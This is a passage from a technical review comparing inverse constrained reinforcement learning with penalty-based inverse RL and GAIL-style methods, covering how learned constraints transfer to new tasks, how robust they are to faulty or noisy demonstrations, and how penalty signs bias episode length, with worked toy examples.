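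So even the plain version, which has no multiplier and no constrained inner loop, did at least as well as ICRL. Results for individual tasks are less decisive. In three of the five, at least one new variant had a clearly higher feasible reward than ICRL at a similar violation rate, but this comparison favors the new variants because only the best of several has to beat ICRL. In the other two tasks, the intervals overlapped on both measures. Scores varied widely between seeds for every method.

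Hugessen and colleagues then added the changes one at a time. Replacing the clip with the leaky ReLU and the L2 penalty helped most. It raised feasible reward significantly on three of the four statistics, with the largest gain on the walker, and raised the violation rate slightly but not significantly. Both results would be expected if the L2 penalty loosens the imitation, as in the three-route calculation, or if clipping had been blocking useful gradients, as Hugessen and colleagues feared. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the activation function and the penalty changed together.

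The changes to the critics mattered less. Used alone, separate critics slightly lowered feasible reward and resets slightly raised violations, though neither effect was generally significant. Using both brought a small improvement, most visible on the pendulum and the half-cheetah. This weakly supports the idea that separate critics were responsible for ICRL's earlier results.

A more serious weakness of the comparison, which Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge, is that their methods learn with SAC while both baselines use PPO, which trains on fresh experience and then discards it. SAC often learns more from the same number of steps, so some of the advantage over ICRL may be unrelated to the multiplier.

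Hugessen and colleagues tried to remove this difference by running ICRL with SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for the cost and the multiplier, for 3 million steps each, and none worked consistently across the five tasks. Kim and colleagues had made a similar combination work, but with extra components, such as alternating between learning the cost and directly copying the expert's actions. The failure could mean that the three-loop method is harder to tune, as Hugessen and colleagues' argument would predict, or that their version lacked something it needed. For their own method, they tuned only the cost network's learning rate, choosing between two values for each task, whereas the benchmark's ICRL uses many task-specific settings.

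Hugessen and colleagues conclude that some forms of inverse reinforcement learning can compete with ICRL, but they don't claim that these are better in every case. Their results support this conclusion by showing that good constraint learning is possible without a constrained inner loop, but they don't measure the benefits or drawbacks of the loop itself.

### Later evidence on the simpler method

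In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the simplified approach inverse reward correction and compare how much data it and ICRL need. They assume a finite problem where the algorithm can sample any state and action. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for ICRL by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring constants that depend on the problem. This factor is about 11 at the discount of 0.7 used in their grid worlds and would be 10,000 at 0.99.

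ICRL uses the extra samples to work out which actions the expert didn't take would have earned more than the expert's. It has to forbid exactly those actions, and they are hardest to identify when the difference in reward is small. A reward correction only has to make the expert's behaviour optimal. The sample counts are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ICRL always needs more data. Yue and colleagues also allow the correction to have either sign, so part of the saving may come from no longer being restricted to prohibitions rather than from removing a loop.

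In their experiments, the correction did train faster than ICRL. It converged sooner in four 7-by-7 grid worlds, and on the half-cheetah IRL-Base reached a violation rate of zero earlier, averaged over three seeds. They adapted code from Hugessen and colleagues and from the benchmark, so the difference between SAC and PPO probably affects this result too.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* tests how much the known reward contributes. The task is to drive a small robot car through the model streets of Duckietown, an autonomous driving research platform. The known reward is for speed, and the rule to learn is to stay in the right-hand lane. The expert is a program that uses exact coordinates from the simulator to steer towards a point ahead on the lane's centre line. Each method trained for 4 million steps with three seeds.

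A car trained by inverse reinforcement learning without the known reward mostly stayed in its lane but hardly moved, as did one trained on a hand-designed reward. A car trained on speed alone drove well but often left the lane. Adding the learned penalty to the speed reward kept the car moving and, on the larger of two circuits, nearly doubled its time in the lane. It still spent more time outside the lane than the cars that barely moved. The test shows the value of keeping the known reward, but without an ICRL baseline it does not show whether a multiplier would have enforced the rule better.

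A method from 2026 also merges reward and safety in one signal, but by replacement instead of subtraction. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, a discriminator estimates whether a state belongs to those the expert visits. The learner receives

$$R=\mathbb I(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\mathbb I(s))\,r_s(s),$$

where $\mathbb I(s)$ is that estimate and $r_s$ is a safety reward that is never positive. If the discriminator is certain that route A is unsafe, the learner gets a penalty there in place of the 3 and not on top of it. The penalty then doesn't have to outweigh the reward, so the scale of the cost, which the multiplier used to adjust, matters less.

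Without the constrained loop, ICRL still needs trial and error in forbidden states. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) list Hugessen and colleagues' method among those whose exploration can be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. Hugessen and colleagues proposed, as future work, combining their approach with inverse reinforcement learning from fixed recordings.

A penalty learned on one task may be too small for another. On the three routes, it stops growing just above 1, which is enough to deter a learner who gains 1 by taking A, but on another task A might be worth far more. Hugessen and colleagues answer that one can reuse the learned cost as a constraint with a new multiplier, while Yue and colleagues find that the penalty alone can fail to keep the learner safe.

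## Does a learned prohibition carry over to new tasks better than a learned penalty?

The main reason to learn a constraint instead of just copying the expert is to reuse it on new tasks, as a driver who learns that a road is closed can use that knowledge on trips to any destination. ICRL is meant to give robots this benefit. On the training task, GAIL-Constraint matched ICRL in 2021, and Hugessen and colleagues' plain penalty later did at least as well. Any advantage prohibitions have should therefore appear when the reward, the environment or the robot's body changes.

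### The 2021 transfer test

Many constraints apply to everyone in an environment, as a speed limit applies to all vehicles. Anwar and colleagues therefore tested whether constraints learned from a simulated ant would work for two other robots. One was the same ant with two legs disabled. The other, called Point, earns reward for moving counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10. The hidden rule still forbade every position below −3 on the horizontal axis, which puts about 40% of that circle off limits.

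Averaged over five seeds, both robots reached the expert's level with ICRL's constraints. With the networks from GAIL-Constraint and the binary classifier, they never broke the rule but earned less than a robot trained with no constraint. Even that unconstrained robot earns little, because the test environment ends an episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the constraints learned by both baselines were too restrictive.

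The test setup suggests a more specific explanation. Anwar and colleagues put every learned network into the same constrained policy step, with a multiplier and a tight budget. This included GAIL-Constraint's discriminator, which had entered the reward as $\log D$ during training. An output of about 1/2 on good behaviour does little harm as a reward term, but in the constrained step it keeps the multiplier rising. Peng and Billard found that the same problem caused the binary classifier to fail on the half-cheetah.

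Both baselines might have worked in the transfer test with Peng and Billard's remedy, a low threshold on the output. The 2021 result therefore shows that ICRL's network works as a constraint for a new robot without adjustment, but it is weaker evidence that the baseline networks had learned the wrong region.

Anwar and colleagues also helped the transfer to Point by choosing the constraint network's inputs. They retrained the network on the ant's x and y position alone, because the ant's other state variables have no counterpart in Point. These two coordinates were the ones the rule could depend on. For a less obvious rule, an engineer might not know which inputs to keep.

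### New objects on a tray

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) compares ICRL and GAIL-Constraint with a version of AIRL that is also given the task reward. In the main task, a tray must carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Each method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers then tested it in 6,000 settings with three kinds of object, two of them new. Half the settings had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random ones.

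The GAIL and AIRL versions had the lowest success rates, though AIRL matched GAIL or did somewhat better. ICRL worked in familiar conditions, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. The proposed method succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs and outperformed ICRL, the next best, by up to 72%.

Jang and colleagues repeat the 2021 explanation that the GAIL and AIRL versions forbid too much. That explanation fits their other two tasks less well. One required a robot to follow a wall at a fixed distance, and the other required it to press on a curved surface while wiping it. In both, GAIL-Constraint often reached the goal but broke the constraint on the way. A discriminator trained on one task can evidently be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

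The winning method learns its constraint as part of a reward, which blurs the contrast between prohibitions and penalties. An engineer specifies only which features the task reward may depend on, such as the distance to the goal. The method infers a total reward by inverse reinforcement learning. It then finds the task reward, using only those features, whose policy comes closest to the expert's, subtracts it from the total, and treats the remainder as a negative cost. For a new task, it adds the new task reward and enforces the old remainder through constrained reinforcement learning, with a new multiplier.

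In a separate test on 100 simulated reaching tasks, this remainder was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the baselines' constraints, including ICRL's, correlated strongly with it. Those constraints had learned part of the old goal, which would explain why they interfered with new ones. The engineer's choice of features probably accounts for some of the difference, since it specifies in advance what belongs to the task. Still, a function learned as a penalty and reused as a constraint transferred much better here than a network trained as a constraint from the start.

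### What AIRL's reward carries with it

The weak AIRL results may seem surprising, because Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. In one test, they successfully used a reward learned from a healthy simulated ant to train an ant with two disabled legs, provided that the reward depended only on the state. They also proved that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, under the conditions on the environment and the reward described earlier.

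Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts whose constraints are known but whose reward is not. They show that, for experts with an entropy bonus, every reward consistent with the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour under all nearby dynamics and all constraint limits if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.

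When an expert obeys a constraint, their behaviour doesn't reflect the reward alone. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, an expert chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2 but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, the expert would take it 88% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning that ignores the limit estimates from the 75% rate that the better action is worth only 1.1 more than the other. If the limit is then lifted, a learner with this reward still takes the better action 75% of the time, while the expert would move to 88%.

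The inferred reward is $r-\lambda c$, with the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed at the value that suited the old task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the policy has an entropy bonus, this combination exactly reproduces constrained behaviour, but they warn that it may fail with other dynamics or other limits. AIRL's claim concerns an expert with the same goal in a changed environment. A constraint must also hold when the goal changes, which requires separating $c$ from $r$ and choosing $\lambda$ again. When the nominal reward is known, subtracting it from the inferred reward leaves a correction, and the dispute is about whether that correction transfers.

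### When a new reward outbids the penalty

Yue and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. In their example, an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of $-1-\beta$ at the unsafe state, for any positive $\beta$, brings the unsafe path down to $1-\beta$ and makes the expert's choice optimal. Suppose that in a new task the unsafe path earns $2+\beta$ and the safe one $1-\beta$. The same correction leaves the unsafe path with

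$$(2+\beta)-(1+\beta)=1,$$

which is more than $1-\beta$, so the learner takes it. With $\beta=0.5$, the corrected unsafe path loses by 0.5 to 1 in the old task and wins by 1 to 0.5 in the new one. A constraint that forbids the unsafe state still forbids it at any reward.

They also work through an example on a grid two cells wide and five long, with a goal worth 10 and one forbidden cell on the direct route. At the decisive cell, a penalty of 3 makes the shortcut worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4. They then double the goal's value and make movement in four cells partly random. With the same penalty, the shortcut is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0. The penalty had to exceed 2.5 in the old task but would have to exceed about 5.8 in the new one.

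A correction leaves the expert's action ahead of each forbidden one by some margin in long-run value. A new task changes the long-run value of every action through its rewards, its dynamics and the new expert's later choices. By their Theorem 5.3, the learner will choose a forbidden action if that action gains more than the margin on the expert's action and also overtakes every other action. In the grid example, the margin was 0.5 and the shortcut gained 3.3 on the detour.

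Lemma 5.2 is the corresponding result for ICRL. It assumes a hard constraint and an accurately estimated cost, and it covers actions that break the rule and would earn more than the expert's action in both the old task and the new one. Any cost function that ICRL could infer is positive on these actions. Because the budget is zero, the learner never takes an action with a positive cost, however small.

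The lemma has a narrow scope because it relies on the definition of feasible costs in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), which keeps only the prohibitions needed to explain why the expert did not earn more. Suppose our driver is also barred from a fourth route, worth 0.5. No optimal driver would take that route anyway, so the minimal set of prohibitions omits the ban on it. If another task makes the route worth 10, the ICRL learner takes it and breaks the rule, just as a learner with a reward correction would.

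A prohibition therefore transfers reliably only if the expert had a reason to break it in the old task. The maximum-entropy form of ICRL sometimes detects the fourth route, because its model assumes that some drivers choose poor routes. For the same reason, it tends to forbid harmless routes that the expert had no reason to take.

Forbidding everything outside the demonstrations would be safe in any task but would sacrifice much of the reward, as the 2021 baselines showed. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound the reward lost by transferring an estimated cost. The bound is small when the new dynamics resemble the old and the learned cost already works well with the new reward in the old environment. The bound assumes an entropy bonus and that every policy reaches each allowed state with at least some fixed probability, which is hard to satisfy for a robot with one destination. Yue and colleagues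 leave reward corrections out of this analysis because they put safety before reward.

### Four grid worlds and a half-cheetah

Yue and colleagues compared learned reward corrections with ICRL's learned costs on four 7-by-7 grids with forbidden cells. In the original tasks, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new tasks, the agent moved at random 10% of the time and the goal rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15. Policies trained with the reward corrections entered forbidden cells in all four new tasks. With ICRL's costs, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. The corrections had converged sooner on the original tasks, in line with their smaller upper bound on the number of samples needed.

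The new rewards made failure likely. All the reward is at the goal, so multiplying it by 15 multiplies the gain from every shortcut by 15, other things being equal, while the correction stays the same. Judging by the colour scales of the published plots, no correction was much larger than 0.4. The result confirms that a fixed penalty is tied to the scale of the rewards it was trained on. It doesn't show how well corrections work when the goal moves but the rewards keep their scale, which is the more common situation for a robot given a new task.

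In two of the grids, the plotted corrections run from about −0.4 to 0, so they act only as penalties. In the other two they reach about +0.2, so they also reward the learner for entering certain cells. ICRL's inferred costs are never negative, and their maximum ranges from about 2.5 in one grid to about 15 in another.

In an appendix, Yue and colleagues repeat the comparison on the half-cheetah, where the rule again forbids positions below −3. The new task multiplies the rewards by 1.1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all the robot's observations. With three seeds, the correction again failed to keep the robot safe in the new task, and ICRL's cost did better.

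Positive corrections cannot explain this failure, because the half-cheetah's correction came from IRL-Base, whose clipped cost can only penalise. The penalty may have been so close to the minimum needed to deter violations that a 10% rise in reward outweighed it. But IRL-Base rescales rewards by their running mean and variance. If the researchers kept that step in the new task, it would have cancelled the rise, and the noisy observations would be the more likely cause.

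### Refitting the multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated the problem of scale. They argue that their method learns the same function as ICRL up to a constant factor. Instead of reusing that function as a fixed penalty, a designer can use it as the constraint in the new task and learn a new multiplier to set the right scale. They conclude that simplifying the training does not reduce transferability. They report no transfer experiment, but the argument is easy to check on the examples above.

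It works for Yue and colleagues' two paths. Treat the correction as a cost of $1+\beta$ at the unsafe state and zero elsewhere, with a budget of zero. The multiplier rises until the penalty exceeds the new difference in reward, which is $1+2\beta$. This happens at

$$\lambda=\frac{1+2\beta}{1+\beta},$$

which is less than 2 for every $\beta$. In the two-column grid, a multiplier just under 2 turns the penalty of 3 into the required 5.8. Yue and colleagues compare a correction whose size is fixed with a cost that goes into constrained training. Much of the difference they measure may therefore come from how the learner uses the function in the new task, and not from how the function was trained.

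The remedy works only if the learned function is zero on safe behaviour and never negative. A correction in Yue and colleagues' sense need not meet either condition. For example, $-r$ is a valid correction because it cancels the nominal reward, which makes every policy, including the expert's, equally good. If the only reward is at the goal, reusing this correction as a cost with a zero budget forbids the robot from reaching the goal.

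Negative costs lead to a different failure. In the previous section's three-route calculation, training the leaky network ended with a cost of 0.269 on B and −0.731 on C. The cost on A has to exceed 1.269 to keep the learner off it, so let it be 1.3. Suppose a new task makes A, B and C worth 10, 4 and 2, while A remains forbidden. The best permitted choice is to take B every time and earn 4. The table shows what the learner does instead when it reuses the correction in different ways.

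| Use of the learned correction | Trips on A | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty added to the reward | 100% | 10.00 |
| New multiplier, average cost at most 0 | 36% | 4.88 |
| New multiplier, average cost at most the expert's highest (0.269) | 49% | 5.94 |
| Negative costs set to 0, then new multiplier and zero budget | 0% | 2.00 |
| Expert's highest cost subtracted, negative results set to 0, then new multiplier and zero budget | 0% | 4.00 |

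A new multiplier alone does not keep the learner off A. Each trip on C lowers the total cost by 0.731, which offsets the cost of trips on A. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because it scales negative and positive costs in the same proportion. Setting negative costs to zero prevents the offsetting, but B still has a small positive cost, so a zero budget forbids it. The learner is then safe but earns half the reward it could.

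The last row combines two fixes. Subtracting the highest cost on any of the expert's trips ensures that nothing the expert did has a positive cost, and setting negative results to zero removes the credits. Jang and colleagues do part of this by setting their limit to the highest cost in the expert's data. They intend the limit to apply at every step, but their written training objective limits the average, which would allow trips on A in this example. Their method nevertheless gave robots the lowest violation rates of all those they compared, so their learned costs probably left less room for such trades.

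The repairs work here because A's cost is clearly higher than anything on the expert's routes. In tasks with many steps, a correction can also contain shaping terms that cancel in the old environment but not in a new one, and no threshold is guaranteed to remove them. The designer also has to keep the old demonstrations to compute the threshold.

Hugessen and colleagues' defence therefore holds for a correction that is never negative and is zero wherever the expert goes. Their own methods only partly meet these conditions. They recommend positive costs partly to improve transfer, and IRL-Plus penalises any cost on the expert's trajectories, but its leaky activation still allows negative values. IRL-Base excludes negative values but has no term that pulls the expert's costs to zero. In theory, ICRL with a hard constraint meets both conditions, because a non-negative cost with a budget of zero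 must be zero wherever the expert goes, or the expert would break the constraint. The advantage in transfer comes from these restrictions on the cost, which a method without a constrained inner loop could also adopt.

### Soft constraints

When the expert may incur some cost, assigning a state a positive cost no longer bans it, and Lemma 5.2 fails. A learner can stay within a positive budget by visiting a high-cost state rarely, or late enough that discounting makes the cost small. The size of the cost then matters in ICRL, as it does in a reward correction.

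A change in rewards still affects ICRL less than it affects the correction. Yue and colleagues repeated the first grid-world experiment with a budget of 0.015 and raised the reward for the goal in steps of 0.2. The correction kept the learner within the limit up to a reward of 1.4 but failed at 1.6, 1.8 and 2, while ICRL's cost kept it within the limit at every value. A policy's expected cost depends on the states it visits and not on the rewards it receives, so a new reward cannot loosen the limit.

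New dynamics can make an inferred constraint fail. In another of their examples, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (all figures omit a common discount factor). The direct route always enters the cell, so the expert avoids it. ICRL might infer a cost of 0.85, which also exceeds the budget and so explains the expert's behaviour equally well. If the direct route enters the cell only 90% of the time in a new environment, its inferred cost falls to 0.765 and the learner takes it, although its true cost is 0.9 and still over budget. As with the fixed penalty, the problem is that training stopped at a value just large enough for the old task. Yue and colleagues recover the guarantee only if the dynamics stay the same and the old optimal policies are still optimal.

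A more basic problem with penalties is that, under soft constraints, two experts can obey the same constraint without any single penalty explaining both, even when their rewards are known. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. For the driver from the first section, the shorter road is worth 10 and the longer one 9, and a budget of 0.1 allows the shorter road on one trip in ten. Without a constraint, this mixture is optimal only if the penalty makes the two roads worth the same, so the penalty must be exactly 1. For a second driver, who values the shorter road at 12, it must be exactly 3. A constraint with a budget of 0.1 explains both drivers. The problem does not arise under a hard constraint, since any penalty above 3 keeps both drivers off the shorter road.

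Even the right penalty for one driver would not make a learner safe. With a penalty of exactly 1, taking the shorter road on every trip earns the same corrected reward as taking it on one trip in ten, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. Lindner and colleagues prove that for some constrained tasks, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has this problem.

Their alternative, CoCoRL, learns constraints without a classifier or an adversary. It represents each demonstrator by the expected totals of a set of features, and counts a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Expected costs are linear in these features, so a mixture of safe policies is safe too. A learner can then maximise any new reward among the safe policies without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. In a driving simulation, the learned constraints transferred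 safely to different tasks and environments, whereas methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies.

The safety proof covers new rewards under the same dynamics. Lindner and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, so the learner's freedom depends on how much the demonstrators' behavior varies. If one driver always takes B and another always takes C, a new learner may divide its trips between them in any proportion. But if the only recordings come from a driver who always takes B, the learner must always take B too, even if B earns little reward on the new task.

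## Does learning only prohibitions make training more robust?

Most experiments have used clean recordings of a near-optimal expert who obeyed the rule, in simulators with little randomness. Real drivers make mistakes, and roads are sometimes icy. Learning only prohibitions might help because a few odd demonstrations can't give the learner a new goal to pursue. The known reward also stays fixed while the rest of the training signal changes.

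Like ICRL, GAIL-Constraint can only penalise, because $\log D$ is never positive. Any difference in robustness between the two must therefore come from something other than the sign of the learned signal.

### Demonstrations that break the rule

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a test with faulty demonstrations. The benchmark's standard demonstrations come from an expert trained on the true constraint, with every trajectory that breaks the constraint removed. With these demonstrations, GAIL-Constraint did better than ICRL on the half-cheetah task. Its reward before any violation was 3,478, compared with 3,025 for ICRL, and it never broke the constraint, while ICRL did so in 40% of episodes.

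For the faulty sets, the researchers made the expert take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As that share rose, the methods violated constraints more often and got lower rewards, especially GAIL-Constraint and the binary classifier. ICRL was the most robust, though its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

Hugessen and colleagues reran the half-cheetah test in 2024 with IRL-Plus, their penalty method without a constrained inner loop. GAIL-Constraint earned no reward before its first violation at any of the three levels. IRL-Plus and ICRL both had violation rates near zero. IRL-Plus earned more than ICRL at all three levels, but its scores varied so much between runs that the difference was significant at only one of them, 20%.

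IRL-Plus can assign negative costs, which act as rewards, so robustness in this test did not require learning only prohibitions. The test covered only one robot and one simple rule. Results also vary a lot between studies, since ICRL violated the rule less here with faulty recordings than in the original benchmark with clean ones.

The three-route example, calculated for this report, suggests why GAIL-Constraint is so fragile. Routes A, B and C earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and A is forbidden. Suppose the expert takes A by mistake on some trips and divides the rest between B and C as before. The table shows how often a learner fully trained without an entropy bonus takes A.

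| Learned signal | Expert on A: 5% | Expert on A: 20% | Expert on A: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Penalty with L2 charge, negative costs allowed | 6% | 24% | 56% |
| Penalty with L2 charge, costs never negative | 7% | 28% | 62% |
| GAIL-Constraint | 24% | 66% | 97% |

GAIL-Constraint raises a 20% error rate to 66% because the known reward, which helps when the expert is perfect, amplifies an imperfect expert's mistakes. While the learner avoids A, only the expert goes there, so the discriminator outputs 1 on A and the penalty is zero. The learner therefore starts taking A to collect the reward of 3. The penalty grows as it takes A more often, but A and B become equally attractive only when the learner takes A on two trips in three. With clean recordings, $D$ is zero on A and the learner takes B every time.

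The two middle rows differ only in the sign restriction, which makes the result slightly worse. A cost that can go negative rewards the learner for taking C, which draws some trips away from A. Without that bonus, the known reward, which is highest on route A, has more influence.

ICRL's protection is different, and appears to come from its tight budget and multiplier, along with the limited length of training. When the learner avoids A and the expert takes it on 20% of trips, the update to the constraint network at A is proportional to $0.2\,(1-\zeta)$. This raises $\zeta$ and weakens the ban, but more and more slowly as $\zeta$ approaches 1. Because the budget is tight, the learner stays off A until the cost has almost disappeared, and training may well end before then. If the expert takes A on 80% of trips, the ban weakens four times as fast, which would fit ICRL's drop at that level in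 the benchmark.

The calculation underestimates IRL-Plus, which kept violations near zero even when 80% of trajectories were faulty. This is probably because a single forbidden step is enough to make a trajectory count as faulty. A robot that briefly crosses the limit spends far less time beyond it than a learner that stays there for most of an episode. The network compares how much time the expert and the learner spend in each region, so it can still find the forbidden region much more typical of the learner.

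### Clumsy experts

An expert can also be safe but inefficient. Kim and colleagues tested this case by adding random noise to every action of their ant experts, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the velocity task and 0.5 in the position task. They recorded 20 trajectories for each task and ran their method with three seeds. The learned constraints no longer matched the true ones exactly, but the resulting policies earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe.

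This agrees with their theorem, which does not assume an optimal expert. The restricted cost class probably also helped, because costs that depend only on position or velocity can't measure most of the expert's clumsiness. The test had no GAIL baseline, so it doesn't show whether an adversarial imitator with the same known reward would have done worse.

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is more sensitive to clumsy demonstrations because their method accounts for missed reward by adding prohibitions. If a driver takes C more often than the model predicts, restricting B may improve the fit.

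### Soft limits

A different response to violations is to treat them as part of the rule. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* does this by limiting only the average cost. Its algorithm fixes a budget $d$ in advance and alternates between two steps. The policy step finds the most rewarding policy within the budget. The constraint step then trains the cost network to minimise

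$$-J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;J(\pi_E,c)-d\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is a mixture of all the learners so far. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed because a learned multiplier oscillated in this step. The first term raises the cost of what the learners did, and the second applies only when the expert's average cost exceeds the budget.

Suppose the expert takes A on 20% of trips. A cost of 1 on A with a budget of 0.2 fits the recordings, and a learner that obeys this constraint can take A on at most 20% of trips, earning up to 2.2 by taking B the rest of the time. The known reward can no longer amplify the violations as it did under GAIL-Constraint. But if those trips were mistakes and A should be closed, the learner will repeat them, because the recordings don't show whether the expert considered the trips acceptable or made them in error.

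The paper compares the method with GAIL-Constraint and ICRL on grid worlds, two versions of a cart-pole balancing task, and the ant and half-cheetah. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned constraint and the true one, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | Soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid world B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
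| Cart, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

GAIL-Constraint found a more accurate constraint than ICRL in four of the six tasks, and it also matched the expert's pattern of visits more closely in four of the six. The paper acknowledges that ICRL may have needed more tuning, but these results give no evidence that its constraint network is inherently more reliable than a discriminator.

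All three methods can only penalise, so the soft-constraint method does better for other reasons. One is its explicit limit on the expert's cost, and another is that it trains the network against earlier learners as well as the latest one. When the researchers used only the latest learner and did not weight the data, the method tended to cycle or diverge on grid world A. Giving more weight to trajectories unlike the expert's helped less, and mostly improved speed.

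The method has a weakness with clumsy experts, which its convergence proof makes visible. The proof covers an idealised version and shows that it ends with the expert's own policy. It relies on the cost

$$c(s,a)=\frac{d}{J(\pi_E,r)}\,r(s,a),$$

which is the reward itself, rescaled so that the expert uses exactly the whole budget. Any policy that earns more than the expert goes over. This "constraint" forbids doing better than the demonstrations, so a slow driver's speed would become the limit. The practical algorithm has no such guarantee and need not end there, but the paper expects that with suboptimal demonstrations it would learn a constraint that makes them optimal.

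### When outcomes are random

A separate problem is that Ziebart's original model gives lucky outcomes too much weight when actions have random outcomes, because the probability of choosing an action depends on the average of $\exp(r)$ over its possible outcomes.

Suppose a coastal road is worth 4 in good weather and 0 in a storm, with equal chances, while an inland road is always worth 2.5. The coastal road is worth 2 on average. A driver who follows the causal-entropy model, which uses that average, takes it on 38% of trips. The older model values it at

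$$\log\frac{e^4+e^0}{2}\approx3.3$$

and predicts 70%. A fitted constraint network would have to explain the missing trips, and would give the coastal road a $\zeta$ of about 0.27 compared with 1 for the inland road. It would have inferred a partial ban from the driver's ordinary good sense.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on the causal model. The learner maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, subject to

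$$J(\pi,\phi_i)\le J(\pi_E,\phi_i)\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where the $\phi_i$ are features that a neural network learns during training. (The published inequality has the two sides the other way round, but the update rule matches this version.) Each feature has its own non-negative multiplier $\lambda_i$, and the learner trains on $r-\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i$. The features are never negative, so the learned term can only penalise. This is close to Hugessen and colleagues' penalty method, a year earlier and with the sign restriction enforced exactly.

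Baert and colleagues tested their method on a grid world that sometimes ignored the chosen action and moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. As this became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and violated the constraint slightly more often, while ICRL deteriorated more. GAIL-Constraint earned the most reward at every level of randomness and violated the constraint most often. They take this as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for constraints.

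GAIL-Constraint's high reward may partly reflect its violations. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that reaches the goal, which gives +1, and the evaluation stops at the first violation. An agent that enters a forbidden cell on its third step therefore scores about −3, while one that takes ten legal steps to the goal scores −8. The violation rates are better evidence than the rewards, but they cover only one GAIL-style method, and Baert and colleagues' own method is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty.

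It also isn't clear that causal entropy explains the lead over ICRL. ICRL's derivation uses the older model, but its policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward and does not overvalue lucky outcomes. The two methods also use different networks. Baert and colleagues first train their feature network to compress and reconstruct the recorded data. Without this pre-training, violations on the swimmer rose from 0.2% of steps to 22% and reward fell from 257 to 165, while violations on the pendulum rose from 11% to 23%. These robots have deterministic dynamics, so causal entropy could not have made the difference there.

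Their method also performed best by a wide margin in a highway simulation built from recordings of German traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable. Even an expert trained on the true rule could not avoid every violation, because some cars start out too fast or too close to another vehicle.

A little randomness can even improve constraint learning. In the benchmark's half-cheetah task, small random disturbances to the robot's motion led ICRL and the binary classifier to learn stricter constraints and break the rule less often. Most methods coped until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. The soft-constraint method showed a similar pattern on grid world A. Its constraint error was 0.08 with no slipping, 0.02 when the agent slipped on 10% of moves, 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 at 50%. Slipping takes the agent to more cells, which gives the network more to learn from, until the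 demonstrations become too noisy. However, the learned behaviour moved further from the expert's with each increase in slipping. The slipping test had no GAIL baseline.

### Penalties and the length of an episode

Whether the learned signal is positive or negative matters most when an episode can end early. In their 2018 paper on Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial imitation method, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues explained that the always-positive reward $-\log(1-D)$ favours long episodes, while the always-negative $\log D$ favours short ones. Either bias can outweigh what the discriminator has learned about the expert.

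On a ten-step trip that ends at the goal, a perfect imitator has $D=1/2$ at each step and collects $10\times0.69=6.9$ under the positive reward. A learner that loiters near the goal might get only $D=0.1$, but each step still adds 0.105, so after 66 steps it has collected as much as the imitator. Under $\log D$, a learner that crashes on its first step, with $D=0.1$, scores −2.3, which is higher than the perfect imitator's −6.9.

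AIRL's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can take either sign and is zero at $D=1/2$, which reduces the bias but does not always remove it. To correct the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a separate state and have the discriminator learn a reward for it. A crash then has a learned value, instead of an automatic zero for every step after it.

A known task reward can remove the incentive to end early. If each good step has a task reward of 1, GAIL-Constraint's signal on perfect behaviour is $1-0.69=0.31$, so the learner benefits from continuing. If the task reward is only 0.1 per step, the total is −0.59 and the learner again benefits from ending early. A task that penalises each time step makes this worse. The bias therefore depends on the scale of the task reward, which the designer chose for other reasons.

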